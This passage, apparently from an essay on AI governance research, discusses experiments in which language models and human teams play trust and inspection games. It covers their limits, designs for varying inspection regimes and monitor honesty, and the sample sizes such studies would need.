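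Language models are cheap to run, so researchers can repeat a game thousands of times. This gives a precise estimate of how one model plays under one set of instructions, a bit like interviewing the same person a thousand times. To learn about governments, researchers would have to show that a model's choices match those of officials in the same game. GPT-4o and Mistral Large are also old models by 2026 standards. The results are more useful as a warning to governments or monitors that use AI for advice, because their choice of model could affect whether they trust a rival.

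None of these studies varies only the trust assumption or only the inspection regime. The language-model study comes closest, but conditional trust changes the regulator's payoffs as well as the user's behaviour, and it has no rival state. A cleaner experiment would give every group the same roles, payoffs and briefing, then randomly assign each to play with no inspections, inspections that catch half of all violations in time, or inspections that catch 90% in time. Another could keep the inspections fixed and tell half the groups that the monitor might lie. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend testing monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns in future versions of their race.

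Such an experiment would need about 170 games with inspections and 170 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cheating from 50% of games to 35%. Running that many would take more than 30 years at the rate of Intelligence Rising's first 43 games. An online experiment could finish much sooner. Perhaps RAND could too, as its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has already run hundreds of simulations, but it would have to add a team playing China and give both sides an agreement they could break.
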